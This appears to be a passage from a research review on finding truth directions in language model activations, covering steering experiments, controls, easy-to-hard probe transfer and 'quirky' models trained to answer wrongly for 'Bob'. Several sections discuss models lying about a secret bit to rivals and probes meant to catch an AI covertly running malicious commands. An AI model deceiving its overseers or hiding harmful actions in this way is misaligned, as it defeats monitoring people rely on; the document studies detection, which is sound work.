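These theorems assume that each intervention changes a single hidden variable, and show that the variable can be found from the resulting data. In a language model, researchers usually have to choose a direction before they can intervene. If their direction mixes truth with popularity, pushing along it changes both, so the result doesn't show which one caused the effect.

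The usual intervention, adding the same vector to the activations for every text, is also weaker than the interventions in the theorems. It shifts a feature's value by a constant but doesn't fix the value or cut the feature off from its causes, so the feature still varies from text to text as before.

A language model may also have many thousands of features, perhaps more than there are values in each activation list. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) extends the linear result to cases with more hidden variables than measurements, but it still requires one perfect intervention for each variable. Tests of truth directions typically try only a handful of candidates. It also isn't known whether features combine linearly or as a polynomial. As *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) points out, assumptions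 that make hidden variables identifiable don't guarantee that the recovered variables correctly predict the effects of interventions.

The theory therefore gives a good reason to intervene, but no guarantee that a direction which changes a model's answers is the truth feature.

### Steering a model along a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran the standard experiment in *The Geometry of Truth*, using the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. They first looked for where in the network truth might matter. They gave the model a false statement, that Chicago is in Canada, and a true one with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They then copied activations from the true version into the false one, one position and layer at a time, and recorded how much more likely the model became to answer "TRUE".

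In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of activations had a large effect. The first was over the city's name. The second was close to the output and already encoded the answer. The third was over the end of the statement and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark thought this third group might store whether the statement was true, so they intervened there.

Their simplest direction is the difference between the average activations for true and false statements:

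$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Adding $\theta$ to the activations for a false statement should make the model treat it as true, and subtracting it should do the reverse. The experiments also tested directions from CCS and from logistic regression, a standard way of training a linear classifier on labels. Each of these two directions was scaled so that adding it would give the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one.

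To measure the effect, they used statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Each prompt contained two labelled examples and then a new statement for the model to label. Let $D$ be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, the size of the effect is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, after adding } \theta} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

If $D$ is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and adding $\theta$ raises the value for false statements to 0.4, the effect is $1.2/1.6 = 0.75$. An effect of 0 means that adding $\theta$ changed nothing, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The table shows some of the results. None of the directions came from Spanish words.

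| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City facts and their negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City facts and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City facts and their negations, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

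The three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the smaller model their directions had very different effects. Accuracy therefore doesn't show how strongly a direction influences the answer.

The last row is more troubling for the test. Its direction came from text that stated no facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, yet it had most of the truth direction's effect when used to make the model treat false statements as true. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true statements about Spanish words are much more probable than false ones, with a correlation of 0.95. They also say that they can't separate truth from related features such as "commonly believed" using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

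### Comparing with random directions and other controls

Any large enough change to the activations can disrupt a model, so later experiments compare the candidate direction with random ones. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to draw directions uniformly at random and scale them to the same size as the tested change. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction chosen in advance. With 8,192 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.01.

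*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports one such test, which used 200 labelled questions to find a direction for correct answers and set its sign, then steered a model along that direction on 617 other questions. Accuracy was 9.1 percentage points higher with the strongest positive push than with the strongest negative one. The difference was −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 points for a direction at right angles to the original.

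Random directions are a weak control because they are nearly at right angles to the directions for popularity, probability and the model's planned answer, as well as to the one for truth. If a direction outperforms them, that shows it has an effect, but not that it represents truth. Comparing it with rival directions, such as the one for likely text, is a harder test. The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using random directions of equal size, matched statements with reversed labels, and paraphrases that preserve the fact as controls.

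*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds random endings as a control. It steers a model just before the missing ending of a sentence, such as the country in a sentence about where a city is, and measures the change in log-probability of the correct ending and of a random ending of the same length. Suppose positive steering changes the correct ending by 0.6 and the random ending by 0.2, and negative steering changes them by −0.5 and −0.1. The difference between positive and negative steering is 1.1 for the correct ending and 0.3 for the random ending, so the effect specific to correct endings is 0.8.

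Across 16 models and three datasets, the scaled effect was 0.439 for the paper's own method and 0.155 for the difference of averages, the weakest of four methods. Marks and Tegmark had found the difference of averages the strongest of three, so the ranking depends on the methods compared and the test used. The score is an absolute value, so a direction that made correct endings less likely by the same amount would get the same score.

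Researchers have also steered models along directions for negation, with clearer results. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference in activations between 150 sentences containing a negation and the same sentences without it. They then added or subtracted this direction while six models translated other sentences. For English sentences, adding the direction introduced a negation in 87–99% of translations and subtracting it removed one from 77–95%, while random directions typically did neither. A translation counted only if it also kept the rest of the meaning. Anyone can check whether a translation contains a negation, but when steering along a direction for truth, the obvious output to check is the model's own answer.

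### Features that models contain but may not use

A direction can separate true statements from false ones well and still be poor for steering the model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found some directions in Llama-3.3-70B that predicted truth across many kinds of statement and others that worked for only one kind. Steering along the specialised directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along a general one slightly lowered it. They suggest that the model may encode general truth without using it to produce truthful answers.

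Failed interventions are hard to interpret. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested a direction related to common-sense causal judgements. Erasing it disrupted the model's internal comparison of paired prompts, which suggests that the model uses it. But pushing activations along it didn't flip the model's yes-or-no answers. Replacing the whole hidden state with one from a matching prompt corrected 57% of the wrong answers, so changing activations at that point in the network could change the answer, but apparently not through one direction alone.

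Erasing a direction without changing the model's behavior doesn't show that the model ignores the information in that direction. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) removed a direction from Gemma-2-9B's activations that revealed a secret bit. The model behaved as before, but a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly from the remaining activations, so the model may have been reading it from elsewhere.

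### When the model's answer sets the sign

A researcher could try to use steering to choose the sign of an unsupervised probe. They would push the activations along the probe's direction, $d$, and check whether "TRUE" becomes more likely. If it does, they would treat that end of the direction as the true one.

This is circular. Suppose the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" is roughly $w^\top h$, where $h$ is the list of activations and $w$ the direction that determines the answer. Adding $\alpha d$ changes the preference by

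$$w^\top(h + \alpha d) - w^\top h = \alpha\, w^\top d.$$

The change is the same for every statement, true or false. It depends only on how much $d$ overlaps with the direction that determines the answer, so a feature for "what I will say" can pass the test as easily as a feature for truth. Choosing the sign that makes $w^\top d$ positive labels as "true" whatever the model tends to call true. This makes the model's answer the anchor, and the researcher could have obtained the same bit by asking the model a few questions. That is fine if the model is usually honest and well informed, but unsupervised elicitation is most useful when the model's answers can't be trusted.

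The ambiguity appears in Jayabahu's experiments. The models played a game in which they were supposed to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In one version, the model had to work out the bit from facts in the prompt. Jayabahu added the same direction to Qwen2.5-14B's activations in different doses and counted how often the model told rivals the truth. The table shows the range of doses over which the effect was steady.

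| | Strongest negative push | No push | Strongest positive push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers when the bit is 1 | 52.6% | 60.9% | 68.9% |
| Truthful answers when the bit is 0 | 18.6% | 14.5% | 11.4% |

The positive push made answers more truthful when the bit was 1 and less truthful when it was 0. A direction for honesty should have made answers more truthful in both cases. A direction meaning "the bit is 1" could produce this pattern if the model reports what it represents, but so could a direction meaning "answer 1". Jayabahu concludes that the test can't distinguish these two explanations. The letters that stood for 1 and 0 changed from trial to trial, so the push wasn't just favouring one character. A similar test on Gemma-2-9B gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

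Lying makes the sign problem worse. If a model reverses the bit before answering, strengthening its representation of "the bit is 1" should make it answer "0" more often. A researcher who set the sign from the answer would choose the wrong one.

Labels and behaviour can give opposite signs for the same direction even without deliberate lying. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones. Pushing towards "invented" should have made a model admit ignorance more often, but it refused less and fabricated more. The paper suggests that the direction reflected differences in how the prompts were built. In this case, the labels gave the correct sign for what the direction detected.

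Choosing the candidate with the largest effect can also be a mistake. On Gemma-2-9B, Jayabahu compared two directions. One was learned from conversations with both allies and rivals, and the other only from conversations with allies, where the truthful answer and the expected answer are always the same. The first was better for reading the bit when the model talked to rivals, but it had a smaller effect on the model's answers. Across the doses tested, the rate of truthful answers when the bit was 1 ranged from 37% to 52% with the first direction and from 16% to 93% with the second.

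### Changing the facts in the prompt

Researchers can avoid relying on the model's answer by changing an input fact with known consequences and checking whether the candidate feature changes accordingly. One of Jayabahu's prompts gives the lengths of two queues and a rule for the bit. Changing only the lengths or only the rule reverses the bit, and changing both leaves it unchanged.

| Items in queue P | Items in queue Q | The bit is 1 if P holds | Value of the bit |
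|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 21 | fewer than Q | 0 |
| 74 | 21 | more than Q | 1 |
| 21 | 74 | fewer than Q | 1 |
| 21 | 74 | more than Q | 0 |

A feature for the bit matches it in all four versions, while a feature that tracks only which queue is longer, or only the wording of the rule, matches it in two. The edits also determine the feature's sign, since it should rise when the bit changes from 0 to 1. The researcher invented the queues and so knows the right answers. The anchor therefore amounts to a set of labels that take little effort to make, arranged to distinguish the bit's feature from particular alternatives.

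The feature should also ignore edits that are irrelevant to the claim. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models themselves do this. Each prompt contained a claim and three statements, only one of which was relevant to the claim. Adding or removing "not" in the relevant statement shifted Qwen3-8B's preference between true and false 37 times as much as the same edit in an irrelevant one. For Phi-4 Mini, the ratio was 15.

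Probes seem less selective. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed supporting, contradicting or unrelated sentences before a statement and measured how probes' truth scores for the statement changed. The probes generally responded to relevant context, but context that should have made no difference often changed the scores too.

Input edits alone don't show whether a feature represents the truth or the model's answer. When a fact changes, an honest model's answer changes with it, so a feature representing either one changes too. Researchers also need cases where the fact changes but the answer doesn't, or the reverse.

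Doan and colleagues built such cases into an experiment that edited inputs and intervened on activations. To find where a model represents whether a claim contains "not", they inserted part of the activations from one prompt into another and checked the model's answer. However, the inserted part could carry the first prompt's answer rather than whether its claim contained "not".

Suppose the receiving prompt contains the statement that John visited a place and the claim that he did, so the answer is "true". In the source prompt, both the statement and the claim are that he did not visit, so the answer is also "true". Copying only the claim's "not" should change the receiving prompt's answer to "false", because the claim would then contradict the statement. Copying the source's answer would leave it at "true". Even on the hardest of these controls, the identified part gave the predicted answer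 88% of the time in Qwen3-8B and 77% in Phi-4 Mini.

An edited prompt is also limited as an anchor for truth because the feature it identifies may track what is true according to the prompt, not what the model represents as true of the world. If a prompt contains the claim that Paris is in Italy, the first kind of feature should mark that claim as true, but the second kind shouldn't.

### Whether use is evidence of belief

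One could reply that the circularity matters less than it seems, because a belief is partly defined by its use. On this view, a pattern in the activations that doesn't affect what the model does is hardly the model's belief, however accurately it matches the facts. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* accordingly lists an effect on outputs as one of its criteria for a valid truth probe. Ying and colleagues define truth directions only by what they encode, but leave open whether use should count too.

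There is also reason to expect models to use truth for more than answering questions. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later, it learned to separate true from false along a line, which helped it predict the text that followed. The researchers also found supporting evidence in larger, ordinary language models.

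The reply is strongest when the effect goes beyond the answer itself. If changing the activations makes a model treat "Chicago is in Canada" as true, the model should also become more likely to say that a flight from Chicago to Toronto is domestic. It isn't obvious why a feature for saying "TRUE" would have that effect. Schouten and colleagues ran a similar test. They moved a premise's activations along a truth direction and checked whether the activations of a related statement moved along the same direction. Their results suggest that such directions help carry information from the premise to the statement.

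This is better evidence than a change in the word "TRUE", because it shows that the model uses the feature in an inference. But models also draw inferences from fiction, popular myths and the beliefs of characters in the prompt, so a feature for "the text treats this as true" could have the same effects. In Ravfogel and colleagues' small model, the feature was useful because true statements appeared alongside other true ones, so a feature for the reliability of the source might have helped just as much.

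## Training on easy questions and applying the result to hard ones

Interventions can help show what a model uses to produce an answer, but they can't show whether the answer is correct when nobody knows the right one. People can usually check answers to easier questions. In easy-to-hard generalization, a researcher trains on easy questions with trusted answers and applies the result to hard questions that lack them. Easy questions take little effort to label, so the researcher can have thousands of labels, but none of them are for the hard questions the researcher cares about.

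### What the method assumes

A probe trained on labelled easy questions already has a direction and a sign. Using it on hard questions assumes that the model represents correctness the same way whether or not people can check the answers.

A probe that is perfect on easy questions can still fail on hard ones. The model may not work out the answer to a hard question, so its activations contain no answer for the probe to read. It may work out the answer but store it along a different direction from the one the probe reads. Or the probe may have learned to detect something else, such as whether most people would accept the answer, which matches correctness on easy questions but not on hard ones.

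These failures are hard to detect. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that directly measuring how well training on an easier task carries over to a harder one requires being able to evaluate performance on the harder one. It suggests either understanding generalization well enough to predict the result or finding better ways to evaluate the hard task. Most experiments currently use hard questions with known answers and hide those answers from the method. They can show how well training carries over from, say, primary school questions to college questions, but not to questions for which humans have no answers.

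### How transfer changes as the gap widens

Early results were encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones, using school science, college science, general knowledge and mathematical word problems. They tested every model on hard questions and calculated

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}},$$

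where the three terms are accuracy after training on easy questions, on hard questions and on none. If a model gets 50% of the hard questions right without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, easy training has recovered 80% of the gap.

The figure was usually between 70% and 100%. Training meant either showing Llama-2-70B ten worked examples, or fitting a linear probe or adjusting the model on 160 questions. Hase and colleagues suggest that the easy questions draw out knowledge the model already has, regardless of how hard the question is. They say this may be because models represent truthfulness in a way that works across subjects and levels of difficulty.

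The results from worked examples are weaker evidence for this than they look, because some of the benefit may not come from the easy answers. On other tasks, examples with random labels recovered more than half of a similar gap. Hase and colleagues checked that trivially simple examples in the right format were not enough to explain their results, but they did not compare against easy questions with random labels, which would have isolated the contribution of the labels. This is less of a concern for the linear probes, which cannot learn the task from random labels.

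People also make fewer mistakes when they label easy questions. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, probes trained on the easy questions did better on college science questions than probes trained on the hard ones.

The benefit shrank when the difference in difficulty was larger. Llama-2-70B recovered 74% of the gap on college questions with worked examples from eighth-grade science, but 57% with third-grade examples. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, where almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions before.

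Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, studied the gap in finer steps and found much weaker transfer. They measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question, using a formula from educational testing called the Rasch model. It gives each model an ability $\theta_j$ and each question a difficulty $\beta_i$, and sets the chance of a correct answer to

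$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is higher by 1 has a 73% chance.

Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each of six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. The gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. Accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, Qwen2.5 14B trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby levels, but its performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. Results varied a lot between benchmarks. On ARC, a set of school science questions, there was almost no transfer from easy to hard questions or from hard to easy. On the mathematics problems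 in GSM8K, there was moderate transfer for Qwen models but not for Llama models.

Part of the disagreement is about what "hard" means. Kordi and colleagues found that questions people consider hard are often not the ones models get wrong. On the MATH benchmark, the correlation between the number of reasoning steps and difficulty for models was −0.08. They argue that earlier studies may have overestimated transfer because their "hard" sets contained many questions that were easy for models.

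For truth elicitation, though, the ideal question is hard for people and easy for the model, because the model then knows something that people can't check. The human measures of difficulty used by Hase and colleagues are closer to this case. The results of Kordi and colleagues matter more for questions that are also hard for the model.

The two studies also use different baselines. Kordi and colleagues compare each trained model with the untrained one, not with a model trained on questions as difficult as the test. Some of their training sets were small, with about 117 questions per level for ARC, and they adjusted all of a model's weights. Some of the losses could come from the training itself, but that wouldn't easily explain why the losses grow with the gap in difficulty.

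### Transfer within one subject

Studies of probes can test the assumption more directly, because they can check whether the activations contain information about correctness that a probe trained on easy questions misses. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) kept the subject fixed and increased only the number of steps needed to judge a statement. Their simplest factual statements are about which country a city is in. A harder example is the statement that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany.

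In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on statements that count over two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements that count over five. A probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the five-city statements were true, but the probe trained on two-city statements mostly failed to detect it.

The easy version may not have required counting. To check that exactly two of two cities are in France, one only has to check whether both are. A researcher might see the two tasks as easier and harder versions of the same question, while the model handles them differently.

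Arithmetic showed a similar decline. Probes trained on sums with one operation did well on new sums of that kind, worse on sums with two operations and worse still on sums with three. Probes trained on two-operation sums also scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The information itself seems to be weaker here. With one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-operation sums scored only 0.59 on others of the same kind, so probes trained on easier sums had little to detect.

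Poulis and colleagues looked only at the last position in each text and at models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the drop. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple facts, and these probes carried over less well to question-answering benchmarks than to logical combinations of those facts. Poulis and colleagues think difficulty could explain this difference.

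More easy labels don't necessarily improve results on hard questions. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes to predict, from a question alone, whether a model would answer it correctly. This differs from predicting whether a statement is true, but it raises the same problem of transfer. Training on 160 trivia questions gave good results on trivia, and 2,560 worked as well as all 48,540. On GSM8K mathematics problems, the same probes stayed near chance however many trivia questions they were trained on.

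### Models that give wrong answers for Bob

In all these experiments, the model's output was at least meant to be ordinary, accurate text. Truth elicitation is most useful when a model gives false answers that nobody can check. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) created such cases deliberately.

They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Given 13 + 25 = 48, the model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob. In another task, which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob decides by looking for words such as "not" and "never". The mistakes are systematic and sometimes plausible, so a probe can't recover the truth just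 by reversing Bob's answers.

The researchers made 12 datasets and trained eight models separately on each, which gave 96 quirky models. They called the easiest quarter of each dataset easy and the hardest quarter hard. They measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number for arithmetic, and by how badly the Pythia family of models did on each question for some of the language tasks.

The main test was to train a probe on Alice's easy questions and apply it to Bob's hard ones. This represents the situation of a researcher who can check the model's answers to easy questions but has to rely on the probe for harder questions that the model answers incorrectly.

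Mallen and colleagues measured success as

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

A probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, scored against the truth, set the floor at 0.53. A probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts set the ceiling at 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79, closing 75% of the gap between the two.

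The table shows six of their seven methods. Percentages are averages over models and datasets. Correct labels determined the sign of the two unsupervised methods, CCS and PCA, in every column.

| Probe | Alice's questions to Bob's | Alice's easy to Bob's hard | All questions to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 89% | 75% | – |
| Difference of averages, contrast pairs | 85% | 72% | – |
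| Logistic regression, question only | 81% | 68% | – |
| Difference of averages, question only | 76% | 69% | – |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66% | 54% | 36% |

The best probe lost 14 percentage points when it moved from easy to hard questions, on top of the 11 it had lost by moving from Alice to Bob. All the methods recovered a good part of the gap, so the models still represented the correct answer when they were about to give Bob's wrong one. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's prompts could identify the correct answer there almost as well as in Alice's.

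The last column is the most relevant to unsupervised elicitation. CCS learns from questions without labels, so it should be able to use all of them, including the hard ones and Bob's. Yet training on all of them reduced its share of the gap from 54% to 15%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58. Alice's correct labels had set the sign, and reversing every probe would have reduced the average AUROC to 0.42, so CCS had mostly found the wrong feature rather than the right feature with the wrong sign.

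Bob's prompts seem to have hurt CCS more than the hard questions did. CCS also trained on hard questions in the first column, where it used all of Alice's, and it still recovered 66% of the gap across all of Bob's questions. The last column is the only one in which it trained on prompts where the model's answer differed from the truth. A feature for what the named character would say fits the CCS loss as well as truth does, and adding Bob's prompts may have given this feature, or another that competes with truth, more influence.

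Choosing which questions to train on can act as an anchor, even if the method uses their labels only to set the sign. The researcher has to know that the model is truthful on the chosen questions, which is easier to establish when the questions are easy.

### How layers and prompts affect the result

The choice of layer also mattered. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's answers usually still predicted the correct answer in Bob's prompts. In later layers, they sometimes predicted Bob's answer instead, which is what the model was about to output. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so the labels can't show which one a probe has learned to predict.

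Mallen and colleagues dealt with this by using the earliest layer that worked nearly as well as the best one on the labelled source questions. Its AUROC had to exceed 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer scored 0.90, they would use the first to reach 0.88. The rule needs no labels for hard questions, but they favoured early layers because they had seen that middle layers transferred better.

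CCS and PCA probes rarely made this switch. Those that did well on Alice's easy questions also tended to do well on Bob's hard ones. Supervised probes with equally good scores on the easy questions could vary widely in accuracy on the hard ones. This predictability is useful to someone without labels for hard questions, although the unsupervised probes were less accurate to begin with.

Unsupervised probes were also much more sensitive to the prompt than supervised ones. On Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when every question used the same template, but none of it when the questions used ten or more varied templates. When the varied prompts all ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct, CCS recovered 52%. Logistic regression on contrast pairs, the best supervised probe, recovered 87% with a single template, 83% with varied templates, and 65% with varied templates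 and the closing question. Varying the prompts seems to have given CCS more features to choose from instead of helping it ignore accidents of wording.

The researchers also used Alice's easy questions to detect when not to trust the model, which is a less ambitious goal. They listed each question's probe scores from every layer and recorded how these lists normally varied. A question counted as an anomaly if its list was unusually far from the average. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. The method doesn't reveal the right answer, but someone could use it to decide when to look for the answer elsewhere.

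These results probably overstate how well probing works. The models had learned correct answers for Alice during training, which may have strengthened the representation that the probes later read. Mallen and colleagues suspect that the training overwrote some of the models' natural mechanisms, and they changed as few weights as they could. On the models they compared, adjusting all the weights reduced the share of the gap that the best method recovered from 76% to 69%.

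They also describe a harder case that the experiment leaves out. Even on easy questions, a model might never use truth to choose its answers, and instead always use some other feature that differs from truth only where people can't check. Training on Alice's easy questions at least gives the probe examples where the model's answers depend on the truth.

### Combining easy labels with unlabelled hard questions

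Mallen and colleagues trained each probe with either labels or the CCS loss. One could instead train a probe with both, using labels on the easy questions to rule out wrong features and the CCS loss on the hard questions to keep the probe relevant to them. Canavan and colleagues tested this in 2026, along with several ways of combining many probes.

The easy set consisted of statements about which of two numbers is larger. The researchers also tried adding other simple facts, but this made little difference in early tests. The hard sets contained mathematical solutions, political claims, comments from news sites and sequences of computer commands. The researchers had correct answers for all the hard sets and used those answers to evaluate the methods.

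The combined method trains one probe on a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{CCS}}(\text{hard questions}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{sup}}(\text{easy questions})$$

The supervised loss, $L_{\text{sup}}$, penalizes a probe for giving a low probability to the correct answer, and $\lambda$ sets how much the easy questions count. In principle, the easy questions determine the sign, and the CCS term adapts the direction to the hard ones.

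But the easy questions can only rule out features that vary among them. Suppose $t$ is a direction for truth, $u$ is a direction for political leaning, and the probe's direction is $t + cu$. If the easy questions are comparisons between numbers, they have no political leaning, so changing $c$ hardly affects the supervised loss. On political claims, a larger $c$ makes the scores more extreme, which lowers the confidence loss in CCS. Minimising the combined loss can therefore produce a probe that mostly tracks politics while still labelling the comparisons correctly.

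The other approach starts with 128 or 256 candidate probes, either random ones or the directions along which the differences between contrast pairs vary most. The final score is a weighted sum of the candidates' scores. One version sets the weights without labels. It adds the probes one at a time, reversing any that disagree with the current ensemble on at least half the questions. This stops the probes from cancelling each other out, but if most of them pick up the same wrong feature, so will the ensemble.

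The other version weights each probe by its performance on the easy set. If $A_i$ is a probe's AUROC there, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{(A_i - 0.5)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(A_j - 0.5)/0.1}}.$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. If one of 128 probes scores 0.9 and all the others score 0.5, the good probe gets 30% of the total weight. With 256 probes it would get only 18%, so adding candidates can dilute a good probe's weight as well as increase the chance of finding one. The formula also gives almost no weight to a probe with an AUROC of 0.1, which would be excellent with its sign changed.

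This is a softer version of using labels to eliminate candidates. It keeps every probe, including those that make mistakes, but still assumes that the best probes on the easy set are also the best on the hard one.

### Features that stand out more than truth

In the sycophancy test, a professor in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to each mathematics problem. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy, and neither of the new approaches fully prevented the loss. The researchers also tried Cluster-Norm, which groups similar contrast pairs and subtracts the averages separately within each group. That should remove differences between the groups, such as which solution the professor preferred, but it didn't noticeably improve CCS or PCA. Rescaling the probes in an ensemble so that their scores varied equally made the results worse.

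On political claims, most methods followed political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, although the two were uncorrelated in the data. Only the ensembles of PCA probes matched correctness better when the prompt asked for it.

On comments from news sites, those ensembles did not repeat their success. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but only bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched sexual explicitness better than toxicity. A researcher without labels couldn't have known which method to trust on which dataset.

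The failure of the probe trained only on number comparisons is perhaps the most surprising, because that probe never saw a political claim in training and so couldn't have picked up political leaning from the hard set. A direction that separates true from false comparisons may also overlap with the model's representation of political leaning. Checking the probe against the easy set's labels would not reveal such an overlap.

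### Unbalanced training sets

A method trained on easy questions doesn't learn from the hard set, so it doesn't matter whether most of the hard examples are true, false or safe. This should help when looking for rare events, such as an AI system doing something malicious.

To test this, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands that an AI system had written while carrying out a task. In the malicious sequences, the system also downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for a harmful program. The methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones after training on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe.

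With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe trained only on number comparisons detected malicious commands with an AUROC of 0.87. The other methods trained on the commands themselves, but none scored above 0.75 when at least 99% of the training sequences were safe. This is the study's strongest result for easy-to-hard generalization.

The same method scored only 0.67 with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The information was at least partly available in that model, since CCS reached 0.75 when the training set was balanced. Two models are too few to show that transfer improves with size. Mallen and colleagues found that more capable models transferred better to Bob's hard questions, but Hase and colleagues found similar transfer in models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

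The command data also contain an unintended clue. A weaker AI model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A classifier that detected only the weaker model's commands would have an AUROC of $0.58 + 0.42 \times 0.5 = 0.79$. Nothing indicates that the number-comparison probe used this clue, and its AUROC of 0.87 is higher than the clue alone could produce, but the clue makes the result harder to interpret.

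Unsupervised methods did poorly on the commands even when the training set was balanced. In *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, a post about the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this to prominent features such as answer length. On the mathematics problems, however, several methods did at least as well when the training set contained only incorrect solutions. Imbalance isn't always the main difficulty, and a method that works despite it on one dataset may fail on another.

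### Questions with no factual answer

Some questions have no correct answer, or none that the model could know. A good method should give uncertain answers to these, but both the CCS loss and labels on easy questions push a probe towards confident ones. The third test therefore mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally, correct solutions would get high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions scores in between.

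Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the variation in all the scores that came from variation among the mathematical ones. If $G$ is the set of mathematical scores and $P$ the set of political scores, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, relative confidence is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}.$$

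This measure is 100% if every opinion gets the average mathematical score, and 50% if the opinion and mathematical scores look the same. All the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods were below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics. If the two averages were equal, a value below 60% would mean that the opinion scores were spread at least 80% as widely as the mathematical ones.

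Methods scored low for different reasons. CCS separated the mathematics from the politics, which makes the last term in the formula large. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the mathematical solutions well but was just as confident about the opinions, and classified all the politically liberal ones as correct. An ensemble weighted by easy-set performance was weaker on the mathematics as well.

A supervised probe did well when the researchers trained it on both kinds of question and gave the opinions a target score of 0.5, so the model did represent a usable difference between the two. But the easy set contained only clearly true or false statements, which gave a probe no examples of when to be uncertain. Adding labelled easy questions with no factual answer might help, though the study didn't test this.

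### No reliable method

Canavan and colleagues conclude that no technique was reliable on any of the three challenges. Combining easy labels with unsupervised training helped only sometimes, as did using many probes. They think earlier evaluations were probably too optimistic, because the datasets were balanced, had clear answers and rarely contained a feature more prominent than truth.

The study has gaps, and filling them could make the outlook better or worse. It didn't test methods that retrain the language model itself, or weak-to-strong methods, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels. Someone could also use a rough classifier to balance the training set first, although that classifier might follow the wrong feature too. Some of the data were unrealistic, particularly the mixture of mathematics and political opinions, whose two sources were easy to tell apart. None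 of the tests involved a model deliberately trying to interfere with the method.

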